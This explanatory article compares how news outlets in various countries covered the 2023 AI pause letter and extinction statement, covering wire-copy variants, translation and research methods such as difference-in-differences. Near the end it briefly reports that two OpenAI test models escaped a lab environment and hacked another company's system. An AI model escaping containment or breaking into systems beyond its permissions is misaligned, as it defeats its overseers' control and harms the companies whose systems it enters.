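# How News Media in Different Countries Covered the 2023 AI Pause Letter and Extinction Statement

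## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the news around them

In the spring of 2023, researchers and technology executives signed two public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), and news organisations in many countries reported both. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems. The second, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared two months later. Its single sentence ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Editors in different countries had the same texts at nearly the same time, so readers can compare their reports.

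Both warnings came during a rush of new products. In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. The company followed it with a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported the release the same day. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, put the model's score on a simulated bar exam around the top 10% of test takers, compared with around the bottom 10% for the previous model. The pause letter then used GPT-4 as its point of comparison.

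### A letter with a demand

In a letter of about 600 words, the signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key company, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write common safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The signatories' other requests concerned government: regulators devoted to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic material, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political upheaval.

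The pause the letter called for was narrow but vaguely defined. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) that the call did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market, and concerned only "a very small pool of actors". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, from 31 March, Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, objected that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute answered that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not name one.

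Four questions near the top of the letter set out the dangers: machines that flood the public with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the loss of control of civilisation. Only the last two belong to what researchers call existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable, permanent catastrophe. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. A reporter could therefore write an accurate story that was mostly about work and disinformation. BBC News' *Elon Musk among experts urging a halt to AI training* opens with fears of "a threat to humanity", but then covers misinformation and jobs before introducing the nonhuman minds with the words "More speculatively".

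Staff at the institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from new technology, wrote the text. They consulted Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several other AI organisations. Everyone else, including Elon Musk, saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Musk, the head of Tesla and owner of Twitter, was also an external adviser to the institute and, through his foundation, a major donor. Other well-known signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Few people at the leading AI laboratories signed, though some researchers at Google's DeepMind did.

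The reported number of signatories to the pause letter varied with the date and the source. On 29 March, Narayan, Hu and colleagues at Reuters gave more than 1,000 in *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing ‘risks to society’*, and two days later the agency gave more than 1,800. That same day the Future of Life Institute claimed over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, together far more than Reuters's total, and Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, wrote of over 30,000 signatories. Vetting probably accounts for most of the gap. According to Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, the institute kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its checks could catch up. The counter on the letter's page stood at 31,810 in 2026. A difference between two newspapers' figures, even 1,000 against 30,000, therefore need not reflect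 anything about their countries.

The institute had good reason to check, because forged signatures from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Bill Gates were at the top of the list before the letter was officially out. Altman's fake signature made him appear to ask his own company to stop. Gorrell reported that the institute removed both names and tightened its vetting, but Altman's name then reappeared. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, found that the list still included a massage therapist named John Wick, which is also the name of a film character.

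### Twenty-two words without one

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, took a different approach with a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It contains no call for a pause, no deadline and no mention of who should do what.

The Center chose this on purpose. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of interventions "dilutes the message". People who disagreed about the exact danger or the remedy could still sign the same sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later described the statement as meant to establish a consensus about risk, and the pause letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear timetable. The drawback of the statement's breadth was that a signatory could agree that extinction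 risk was a global priority and still go on to train a larger model.

More than 350 people had signed by the day of release, including the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had also signed. They shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted the absence of Meta's leaders. The Center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. The sentence then reached the laboratories, where some employees signed it. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

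Bengio, Russell and Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, signed both texts, and Hendrycks had publicly defended the March letter. Altman and Gates, whose signatures had been forged in March, appear on the Center's list. The Center's press release does not name Musk among the notable signatories.

### What reporters could do with each text

Researchers who study news use the word "frame" for the way a reporter or editor selects and stresses some aspects of an event, and so suggests what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. For example, two invented headlines about the pause letter could be "Scientists warn that AI race is out of control" and "Musk tells rivals to stop work for six months". Neither is false, but the first presents the technology as the problem and the people who understand it as worried, so readers expect to hear about safeguards. Readers of the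 second learn about a quarrel between businesses and wonder what Musk stands to gain.

Prominence, which is separate from framing, is how much coverage an event gets and how visibly editors place it. The Musk headline would have the same frame whether it ran across a front page with a photograph or above a four-line story on page 17.

In March, Musk's fame gave reporters an obvious way into the story. Narayan and colleagues put him first in both their headline and their opening sentence, and BBC News also led its headline with him, although he had not written any of the letter. Reporters also covered disagreement about the letter. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called parts of it "unhinged AI hype" on Twitter, even though it cited her research. Johanna Björklund, an AI researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, saw no need "to pull the handbrake" and preferred stricter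 rules on transparency. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, liked the idea of a pause but told Hendrix that a good one would also cover systems already in use. Some signatories also had reservations, including Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, who said that the letter "isn't perfect". A concrete demand makes such articles easy to write, because a reporter can ask almost anyone whether they support it.

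In May, company chiefs were warning about their own product, and the statement contained no proposal to support or oppose. Many readers probably found the warning strange. Roose remarked on the "unusual position" of executives who were racing to build a technology while arguing that it posed grave risks. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Goudarzi (2023) asked why anyone would release, and keep improving, something they feared so much. This leads easily to questions about motives, which reporters had also raised in March, though mainly about Musk.

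Headlines about the extinction statement emphasized different signatories. The Center titled its press release "Top AI Scientists Warn", while Germany's international broadcaster, DW, ran *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) and the *New York Times* headline referred to "industry leaders". All three descriptions are fair, since both scientists and executives signed, but they frame the warning differently. A scientist who warns about AI sounds like someone reporting a danger, while an executive sounds more like someone who may be responsible for it. Two headlines are far too few to show how the press in general, or in any one country, described the signatories.

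The statement's length also mattered. It was 22 words long, and DW pointed out that its preamble was more than twice that. A journalist who quoted it in full had to fill the rest of the article with other material. Roose used Altman's recent appearance before the US Senate, a White House meeting, OpenAI's own proposals for regulation, the doubts of sceptics and the March letter. A newsroom in another country could use its own experts and politicians. One might therefore expect coverage to differ more between countries in May than in March, when the letter itself supplied plenty to summarise.

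### Dates, and the other AI news

The pause letter is dated 22 March, but it became news on Wednesday 29 March. In between, the institute had circulated it under embargo, which probably explains the delay. Under an embargo, journalists see a text early and hold their reports until an agreed time. Somebody shared the letter on social media too soon, which is how the forged signatures came to light before the official release. Later accounts often keep the earlier date. In *The Pause Letter*, for example, Aguirre (2024) marked the anniversary on 22 March 2024 with the words "One year ago today". Measurements of news coverage should start from 29 March. The Center released the extinction statement on Tuesday 30 May, and newsrooms reported it the same day.

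Neither text had the news to itself. These were some of the other AI stories of those weeks:

- **14 March:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **27 March:** Europol, the European Union's police agency, warns that criminals could misuse systems like ChatGPT for phishing, disinformation and cybercrime.
- **29 March:** The British government publishes its plans for regulating AI, on the day the pause letter becomes news.
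- **Early May:** Hinton leaves Google so that he can speak more freely about the potential harms of AI. The *New York Times* report on his departure dates from 1 May.
- **May, before the Senate hearing:** Altman, Hassabis and Amodei meet President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation.
- **16 May:** Altman testifies before a US Senate subcommittee, alongside Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).
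- **The week before the statement:** Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI propose an international AI safety body on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Some of these stories linked AI with nuclear weapons before the statement did. At the hearing on 16 May, two weeks before the Center published the statement, Senator Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out to be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. An article from late May that mentions both AI and the bomb is therefore not necessarily about the statement.

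Monthly counts of AI articles are also hard to interpret, because both texts became news at the end of a month, the letter on 29 March and the statement on 30 May. Such counts split each story in two, with the first reports in one month and the later reaction in the next. The March total will include coverage of GPT-4, and the May total will include coverage of Hinton's resignation and Altman's testimony.

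## What the two events can show about differences between countries

In a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control does roughly what an experimenter would have done. The two warnings of 2023 seem to qualify, because newsrooms in many countries received an identical text at about the same time. But the best-known natural experiments also include a group that the event did not affect. When the American state of New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992 and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger used Pennsylvania's fast-food restaurants to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the rise.

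The pause letter was available to newsrooms everywhere, so no country's press can show what AI coverage in April 2023 would have looked like without it. If German newspapers ran more articles about extinction after 29 March than before, some of the increase may have come from the letter and some from GPT-4, and a count of German articles alone cannot separate the two effects. But the letter was a common stimulus, an identical event that reached all the countries at once, so researchers can compare how the countries responded to it. They can measure, for example, whether coverage changed more in Germany than in Spain.

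### Subtracting one change from another

The standard tool for this is difference-in-differences. In an invented example, 4% of AI stories in country A mention extinction in the month before the pause letter, and 10% do in the month after it. In country B, the share rises from 3% to 5%. The increase is 6 percentage points in country A and 2 in country B, so the difference-in-differences is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points. Comparing only the later shares would give a difference of 5 points, but 1 of those points existed before the letter.

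Each country's change is the sum of the letter's effect and whatever would have happened anyway (the trend). Subtracting one country from the other gives:

change in A − change in B = (effect in A − effect in B) + (trend in A − trend in B)

The parallel trends assumption is that both shares would have moved by the same amount without the letter. If it holds, the last bracket is zero, and the 4 points are the difference between the letter's effects in the two countries. For example, if both shares would have risen by 1 point anyway, the letter's effects were 5 points in A and 1 point in B, a difference of 4. But if A's share would have risen by 3 points anyway and B's by 1, the effects were 3 points and 1 point, and only 2 of the 4 points are due to the letter.

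*Subgroup Difference in Differences to Identify Effect Modification Without a Control Group* (Shahn, 2023) gives a short proof that the subtraction works even when every group experiences the event and nobody can estimate the effect in any single group. The proof depends entirely on parallel trends, an assumption Shahn calls "extremely strong and untestable". It can't be tested here because nobody can observe a spring of 2023 without the letter. Researchers can check whether the two countries' shares moved together in earlier months. If they did, the assumption is more believable but still not proven.

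The "before" period also has to be unaffected by the event. This is nearly true for the pause letter, but some journalists had the text under embargo before 29 March, so a careful researcher would leave out the preceding week. The condition is harder to meet for the extinction statement, because the weeks before 30 May already included the aftermath of the pause letter, Hinton's departure from Google and Altman's Senate testimony. In a country where reporters had spent those weeks writing about extinction, the share would start high and might barely rise in June, which would make the press look indifferent to the statement when it had only started covering the subject earlier.

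Even a sound estimate of 4 points would not explain why the countries differ. *Factorial Difference-in-Differences* (Xu, Zhao and Ding, 2024) examines studies in which an event affects everyone, and its main example is China's Great Famine of 1958 to 1961. Deaths rose less in counties with more social capital, which the original researchers measured by the density of genealogy books. Under parallel trends, this shows that the famine did less harm in those counties, but not that social capital protected them, since they may also have been richer or better governed. To show that it did, a researcher must rule out every other trait that goes with social capital and also affects the change in mortality.

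The same problem arises when comparing newspapers across countries. If mentions of extinction rose more in countries that were drafting AI laws, the laws might be the reason, or those countries might have more science reporters. Xu and colleagues add that it barely makes sense to ask about the causal effect of some traits, such as a place's geography, because nobody can say what it would mean to change the trait and hold the rest fixed. Being France is probably such a trait. Having an AI bill before parliament is a better candidate for an explanation because we can imagine changing it alone.

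### Where false differences come from

Parallel trends fail most obviously when something else happens in one of the countries in the same week. British editors, for example, had a second reason to run AI articles on 29 March, because their government published its plans for regulating AI that day. Articles about those plans could have raised the number of AI stories while lowering the share that mention extinction, if they covered only ordinary regulation. A worldwide story such as the release of GPT-4 is less of a problem, because the subtraction removes whatever it adds equally to both countries.

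Countries also started from different levels of AI coverage. Suppose that in an invented country C, the share of stories mentioning extinction rises from 1% to 3%. C's share has risen by 2 percentage points, compared with 6 in country A, but it has tripled, while A's has multiplied by 2.5. C's press therefore responded less than A's in percentage points but more in proportion to its starting level. Parallel trends on one of these scales generally rule out parallel trends on the other, so a researcher should report both. The starting level was also rising fast in early 2023. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025), a review of 55 studies, cites two that compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after. In both, the number of AI articles rose about sixfold.

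Translating search terms can create apparent differences between countries that don't exist in their coverage. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, searched English and German newspapers for the full term but left out "AI" and its German equivalent "KI", which brought in too many irrelevant results, such as authors' initials. In Italian, "ai" is also an everyday word for "to the". A German reporter can translate "extinction" as *Aussterben* (dying out) or *Auslöschung* (obliteration), and a researcher who searches for only one of them will find the German press calmer than it was. Even in English, journalists used inconsistent names for the texts. CNN (2023) called the extinction statement a "one-sentence open letter", so a search for "open letter" in early June picks up articles about both warnings.

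Many researchers avoid translation by using only English-language sources. Of Sanguinetti's 55 studies, 23 covered English-language media alone, and 31 included the United States or the United Kingdom. A sample in English can still cover many countries, but it may represent them badly. People who read an English-language newspaper in Delhi are not a cross-section of Indian readers, and English-language news sites in Japan or Germany are largely for foreigners. Such outlets probably resemble one another more than other outlets in those countries do. If so, an English-only sample understates national differences.

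Paywalls can bias a sample in either direction. A researcher who collects articles from the open web misses those that only subscribers can read. If the serious newspapers charge in one country and not in another, the researcher ends up comparing one country's broadcasters and tabloids with the other's broadsheets. Zai and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using Factiva, a commercial archive, and choosing one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each country. But two newspapers then have to represent each country's whole press.

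### Copying between newsrooms

Newsrooms republish one another's stories, often with permission. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) is a CNN wire story about a later open letter, and ABC11 Raleigh-Durham and ABC7 Chicago published it on the same day under the same headline. A program that counts web pages would count three reports, although one newsroom wrote the story. News agencies also supply stories to newsrooms in different countries, so similar coverage in ten countries may reflect the judgement of a few agency reporters.

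Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In the 1880s the statistician Francis Galton asked whether societies with the same custom had each arrived at it independently or had taken it from a common source. If they had copied it, the societies should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

Treating similar countries as independent can produce many false correlations. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) simulated data for 236 nations in which neighbours resembled each other but the two traits under study had no causal link. An ordinary regression should give a false positive in about 5% of such cases, but the rate reached as high as 77% when neighbours resembled each other strongly in both traits. The researchers also reanalysed twelve published correlations. After they controlled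 for geography and shared ancestry, half of the estimates were compatible with no association. A study of the 2023 warnings would have perhaps ten countries to work with. Four of them could be Germany, France, Spain and Italy, which share EU law and whose newspapers draw on some of the same news agencies, so they would count as fewer than four independent observations. A correlation across ten such countries between privacy law and alarm about AI, for example, would be very weak evidence.

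Pfetsch and Esser (2008), in *Conceptual Challenges to the Paradigms of Comparative Media Systems*, agree that global connections make it harder to tell homegrown features of a country's media from imported ones, but they still defend national comparisons. "Media systems are not empty containers", they write, and the way journalists respond to an outside stimulus reveals something about the conditions they work in. This seems right for the two warnings, because an editor who prints agency copy unchanged is responding differently to the same text than one who adds comment from a local professor.

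Researchers should record which stories are copies rather than just delete the duplicates, because whether a copy counts depends on the question. The CNN story counts at each station when measuring prominence, since readers in both Chicago and Los Angeles could see it, but it counts only once when measuring how much doubt journalists expressed.

### A codebook for the two warnings

To compare the articles, researchers need a codebook, the written rules by which they sort articles or passages into categories. One that fits the two warnings could look like this:

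| Variable | What the coder records | Rule for a hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Pause letter, extinction statement or both | Go by the text that the writer describes, not by the label "open letter" |
| Placement | Front page or inside; headline, opening or further down; length | If the warning appears only below the third paragraph, record a mention, not a story about it |
| Origin | Staff report, agency copy or a mixture | Record a mixture if the newsroom has added a source of its own |
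| Critics quoted | How many, their profession and their country | Record signatories with reservations, such as Gary Marcus, separately |
| Motive attribution | Whose motive, which motive and who alleges it | The passage must offer a reason for signing, beyond the one the signatories gave |
| Domestic law | Any law, bill or regulator at home | Record separately whether the writer connects it to the warning |

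Coders will probably disagree most about motive attribution. Roose's remark about the "unusual position" of the executives who signed in May does not count under the rule above, because he points out a tension without offering a reason for signing. A coder who inferred a motive from the remark would count it.

Researchers measure such disagreement by giving the same articles to several coders. The raw percentage of matching answers is flattering, because coders who guess will also match some of the time. Zai and colleagues used a measure named after Robert Brennan and Dale Prediger, which corrects for this. With *p* as the share of matching answers and *k* as the number of categories, it is:

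κ = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 articles contains a motive attribution, and they agree on 85. If they had tossed coins instead, they would have agreed on about 50, so κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A κ of 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by guessing, and 1 means they agreed on every article.

Zai and colleagues' eleven coders reached agreement scores of 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for who was speaking. The researchers considered these scores satisfactory, but the coders needed two training sessions and three rounds of test coding to reach them. The last round covered 110 articles, in which the coders recorded 747 frames.

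Disagreement between coders distorts a comparison of countries most when coders working in different languages apply the categories differently. Suppose that 20% of articles in both Britain and Germany contain a motive attribution, but the German-speaking coders miss a quarter of theirs. The study would then report 20% for Britain and 15% for Germany, even though the true rates are the same. High agreement within each team would not reveal this error. The researchers would need bilingual coders to code articles from both countries, and would have to report agreement between the teams as well.

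Most of the variables in the table also can't be measured before the two events. Difference-in-differences suits mentions of extinction, because journalists wrote about extinction before March 2023. But other variables, such as whether an article questions the signatories' motives, apply only to coverage of the events themselves. For these, a researcher can compare countries only after the events and cannot subtract each country's ordinary habits, such as reporters' usual suspicion of business leaders.

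Having two warnings helps a little. For example, the share of articles with a motive attribution might rise from 10% in March to 30% in May in one country, but only from 10% to 15% in another. A constant habit cannot explain the larger rise in the first country, but a stronger reaction to the company chiefs who signed in May could.

### Human coders against software

Hand-coding thousands of articles in six languages is slow and expensive, so researchers often use software. Zai and colleagues tried both methods on eight newspapers from Switzerland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found 2,594 articles, 1,588 of which contained at least one frame. One program identified people and organisations that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, and another grouped words that tend to occur together into 100 topics with a positive, negative or neutral tone. Two of the researchers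 then matched the topics to frames by hand.

The two methods gave very different pictures of who was speaking about AI:

| Speakers | Human coders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

Part of the gap arises because the methods counted different things. The human coders recorded only people who put forward a frame, while the program included anyone who appeared as a subject. A sentence such as "The president arrived on Tuesday" adds to the politicians' total although the president has expressed no view. The program also undercounts journalists, because they rarely name themselves in their own articles. Overcounting politicians would be a serious error in a study of the 2023 warnings, since a researcher might conclude that journalists were tying the story to politics at home when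 they had only mentioned a minister.

The two methods gave more similar results for subject matter. Progress was the most common frame in both, at 35.5% for the human coders and 29.6% for the software. Their results for tone differed: within the progress frame, the human coders found mostly favourable passages and the software mostly unfavourable ones. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the program's reliance on combinations of words without their context. A writer may use "extinction" to express fear or to mock people who are afraid, so counting grim words is a poor measure of how much doubt reporters expressed.

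The sample ends on 17 November 2022, before ChatGPT and both warnings. The researchers also pooled the four countries, so the results do not show whether the software made the same errors in German as in English. Zai and colleagues expected large language models to overcome some of the problems, and the models of 2026 follow context far better than the programs they tested. A researcher who used one would still have to check it against human coders in every language, for the same reason that researchers have to check two human teams against each other.

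### The study that is missing

Searches in English up to December 2026 found no published study that applied a single codebook to coverage of both 2023 warnings in different countries, though one may exist in another language. Only ten of the 55 studies in Sanguinetti's review compared countries, and Sanguinetti says this shortage of comparisons makes national differences harder to detect.

Some studies come close to comparing how countries covered the two events. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) covers six countries and *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) covers six world regions, but both sort coverage by kind of risk rather than by event. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) traces six broad narratives through an English and a Spanish collection of articles from 2019 to 2024. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises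 a comparison of the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes both warnings. The researchers found that all three newspapers treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its direction as open. This finding describes three years of coverage, and the response to a particular letter could have been quite different.

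For now, comparing how countries covered the two warnings means combining national studies, broader international ones and the original news reports. The studies use different search terms, periods and categories, so a gap between two countries' figures may come from the methods. A difference is more convincing when the same researchers applied the same rules to both countries, or when it is plain in the articles themselves.

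### Later warnings as repeat events

Two warnings from a single spring are weak evidence about a country's press, because other news at home may explain the coverage. Later warnings came amid different news. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a "Statement on Superintelligence". PR Daily, in *Open letter on AI safeguards puts pressure on tech companies to respond*, summarised it as a call for a global pause on systems that could outsmart humans until there is solid proof that people can keep them safe and under control. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

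If reporters in one country questioned the signatories' motives more than reporters in another on all four occasions, one week's news would not explain the difference well. If the countries' order kept changing from one occasion to the next, the differences probably came from each week's news rather than from lasting differences between the countries.

The signatories also changed from one statement to the next. The heads of leading laboratories signed in May 2023 but not in March. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Media room*, the first signatories in 2025 included Bengio and Hinton again, but also Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the British actor Stephen Fry. The signatories in 2026 were company insiders. If journalists mainly distrust people who profit from AI, they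 should attribute motives to signatories most often in May 2023 and July 2026. Musk complicates the prediction for March 2023, since he had business interests in AI.

The later events are imperfect repeats. Robinson's name gave Irish editors a local story that editors in Japan did not have, so the same text did not have quite the same news value in both countries. The 2026 signatories addressed one government, which made the letter domestic politics in the United States and foreign news everywhere else. The letter also came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a lab environment and hacked another company's internal system, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' copy of the CNN story. In newspapers that had covered the escape heavily, coverage would already have been highly alarmed before the letter, and editors would have had reason to keep writing about the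 escape afterwards.

The signature count changed again. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July, and the letter's page later listed 1,171. Researchers comparing all four events should therefore save first-day versions of the articles and letter pages, and use the same outlets and codebook throughout.

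## How news agencies and translations carried the story abroad

The Future of Life Institute posted the pause letter on its public website, and a few newsrooms republished it. In South Africa, Daily Maverick's *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023) is the letter itself, with the institute as its author. Other outlets took a report from a news agency, and some shortened it, reworded it or mixed it with other copy. To judge what a Peruvian or Italian editor did with the story, a researcher needs to know what text the editor started from. The cases below illustrate how wording changed between newsrooms, but they are not a sample, so they can't show how often it changed.

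Mila (2023), the Montreal AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, also sent reporters a press release on 29 March, which the Australian news agency AAP carried. The release named Bengio in the first sentence and put Musk third in its list of other signatories, after Yuval Noah Harari and Stuart Russell. It also invited journalists to question Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, online that day. Mila had an obvious reason to put its founder first, but a reporter working from the release would have started with a scientist, whereas the news agencies started with Musk.

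### One Reuters report, several versions

The earliest Reuters version found is the Philippine outlet Inquirer's *Musk, experts urge pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4* (2023), posted at 2:45 pm on 29 March, the middle of the night in New York. RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, used the same opening sentence in *Experts urge pause on training powerful AI systems* (2023) but left Musk out of the headline. A coder who looked only at headlines would conclude that Musk mattered more to the Philippine editors than to the Irish ones. In Australia, the opening of The New Daily's *Musk, experts urge pause to AI systems* (2023) closely matches BBC News's, with Musk's name added, and is followed by sentences from Reuters.

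Reuters then expanded the report. In the longer English versions, the signatories want a pause in "developing" powerful systems instead of "training" them, which is broader than what the letter asked for. The versions also differ in whom they quote:

| Where the version appeared | Position of the line on Musk's funding | Named critic of the letter | Musk's own dealings with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
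| Lincoln Daily News, United States | 6th paragraph | None | Tesla's autopilot |
| ThePrint, India | 8th paragraph | Johanna Björklund | Tesla's autopilot |
| Our Today, Jamaica | 4th paragraph | James Grimmelmann | Autopilot, his complaints about regulators, a recall of more than 362,000 cars |
| Latina, Peru (in Spanish) | 4th paragraph | None | None |

*Musk, experts urge pause on AI systems, citing 'risks to society'*, the American version of the Reuters report, has three bylines (Narayan, Hu and Coulter, 2023). The Indian version, by Narayan and colleagues, has a fourth, for a reporter in Stockholm, which probably explains why it quotes Björklund, who works at a Swedish university. The Indian site ThePrint labels the report as "auto generated" from the Reuters feed, so its editors did not seek out a Swedish sceptic. KSL, a news site in Utah, ran a nearly identical text by Narayan and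 colleagues but made Björklund's criticism more prominent by setting her remark about the handbrake as a large pull quote, alongside one from the letter.

Paywalls also shorten reports. Malaysia's *The Star* has the same headline and opening as the Jamaican site, but non-subscribers see only the first two paragraphs of the report by Narayan and colleagues, which contain no criticism.

### The Peruvian text

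Latina, a Peruvian broadcaster, published Reuters' *Elon Musk y otros piden una pausa en la inteligencia artificial*. The article named the Musk Foundation as the institute's main funder, citing the European Union's transparency register. Latina did not have to research this itself, because the three long English versions in the table contain the same claim and source.

The Spanish text is closest to the Jamaican one, by Narayan and colleagues. It includes the funding line, Gary Marcus's support for slowing down, and the fact that the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet and Microsoft had not signed. It lacks the recall, Suresh Venkatasubramanian's comment that a few companies hold most of the power to build such systems, and the criticism from Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, who called Musk's signature "deeply hypocritical" given how hard Tesla had fought accountability for its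 self-driving cars. But it has "training" in the opening sentence, as the earliest version does, and it includes a remark by Marcus about "serious harm" that appears in the Lincoln Daily News but not in the Jamaican text.

This mixture suggests that the translator worked from one or more intermediate versions. The English text may not yet have included Grimmelmann, or either Reuters' Spanish-language staff or Latina may have cut him. Only a cut by Latina would be a Peruvian editorial decision, and Latina might have made it for length. The translator also garbled the letter's question about machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", turning them into machines that could surpass us in "número, inteligencia, obsolescencia y reemplazo" (number, intelligence, obsolescence and replacement).

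Two days later Reuters corrected a follow-up story to describe the Musk Foundation as a major donor, not the primary one. The page from Latina in Peru, last updated in July 2024, still has the old wording. The difference matters because readers could take the funding line as a hint about the letter's motives. Other newsrooms described the connection more loosely. CNN's *Elon Musk and other tech leaders call for pause* (Kelly, 2023) uses the phrase "a nonprofit backed by Musk", and El Cronista in Argentina called Musk a contributor and adviser. The Peruvian and Argentine descriptions may differ only because their editors worked from different texts.

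### Agence France-Presse in Asia and Africa

Agence France-Presse (AFP) sent out its own report from Paris, *Musk and experts call for halt in 'giant AI experiments'* (2023), which began "Billionaire mogul Elon Musk and a range of experts". Manila Bulletin and The Edition in the Maldives both published 2023 articles with the same headline and opening. In Nepal, the *Republica* site credited the report jointly to AFP and RSS, the national news agency.

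Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster, changed the AFP text slightly for its African audience. Its version, *Musk, Others Urge Caution on AI*, drops the words "Billionaire mogul", and the headline describes a demand for a halt as a call for caution. A program that measures hostility to business leaders would rate VOA's opening as friendlier to Musk than the Nepalese one because of those two missing words.

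A researcher's picture of Philippine coverage depends on which outlet they pick. The *Manila Bulletin* opened with the same sentence as outlets in Nepal and the Maldives, while the *Inquirer* opened with the same sentence as RTÉ in Ireland. This is a simple case of Galton's problem, in which similarities between countries come from a shared source, here the news agency that supplied the outlets.

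### A group around Elon Musk

The German daily *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) ran *Offener Brief von Tech-Größen* (2023) under a headline that begins "Gruppe um Elon Musk" ("group around Elon Musk"). The pause letter has no equivalent phrase. The closest wording is in Reuters' opening, "Elon Musk and a group of artificial intelligence experts", but the FAZ credited no agency, and its writer could have taken every quotation from the institute's website. "Gruppe um" is a common German way to describe a group with one well-known member. It can also suggest that this person leads the group, but Musk did not lead this one and had no part in drafting the letter.

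Below the headline, the FAZ mentioned AI researchers before Musk and translated all four of the letter's questions about danger. It kept the calls for a government moratorium, new regulators, monitoring of powerful systems, and audits, but dropped the requests for watermarks, legal liability and public research money. It added an explanation of "black box" models and a mention of Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that builds language models. It did not mention the institute's funding or any critic of the letter. It introduced Tegmark as a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but did not say that he ran the organisation behind the letter.

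DW, another German newsroom, left Musk out of the headline and opening of its English-language article *Tech experts call for 6-month pause on AI development* (2023). The FAZ headline is therefore poor evidence of a German preoccupation with him.

### How "arms" got into the race

The signatories asked for a step back from "the dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", as quoted in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023). An English report that survives as Today in the Markets' *Musk and other tech experts call for 'pause' on advanced AI systems* called this a "dangerous" arms race. The quoted adjective came from the letter, but the journalist added the word "arms".

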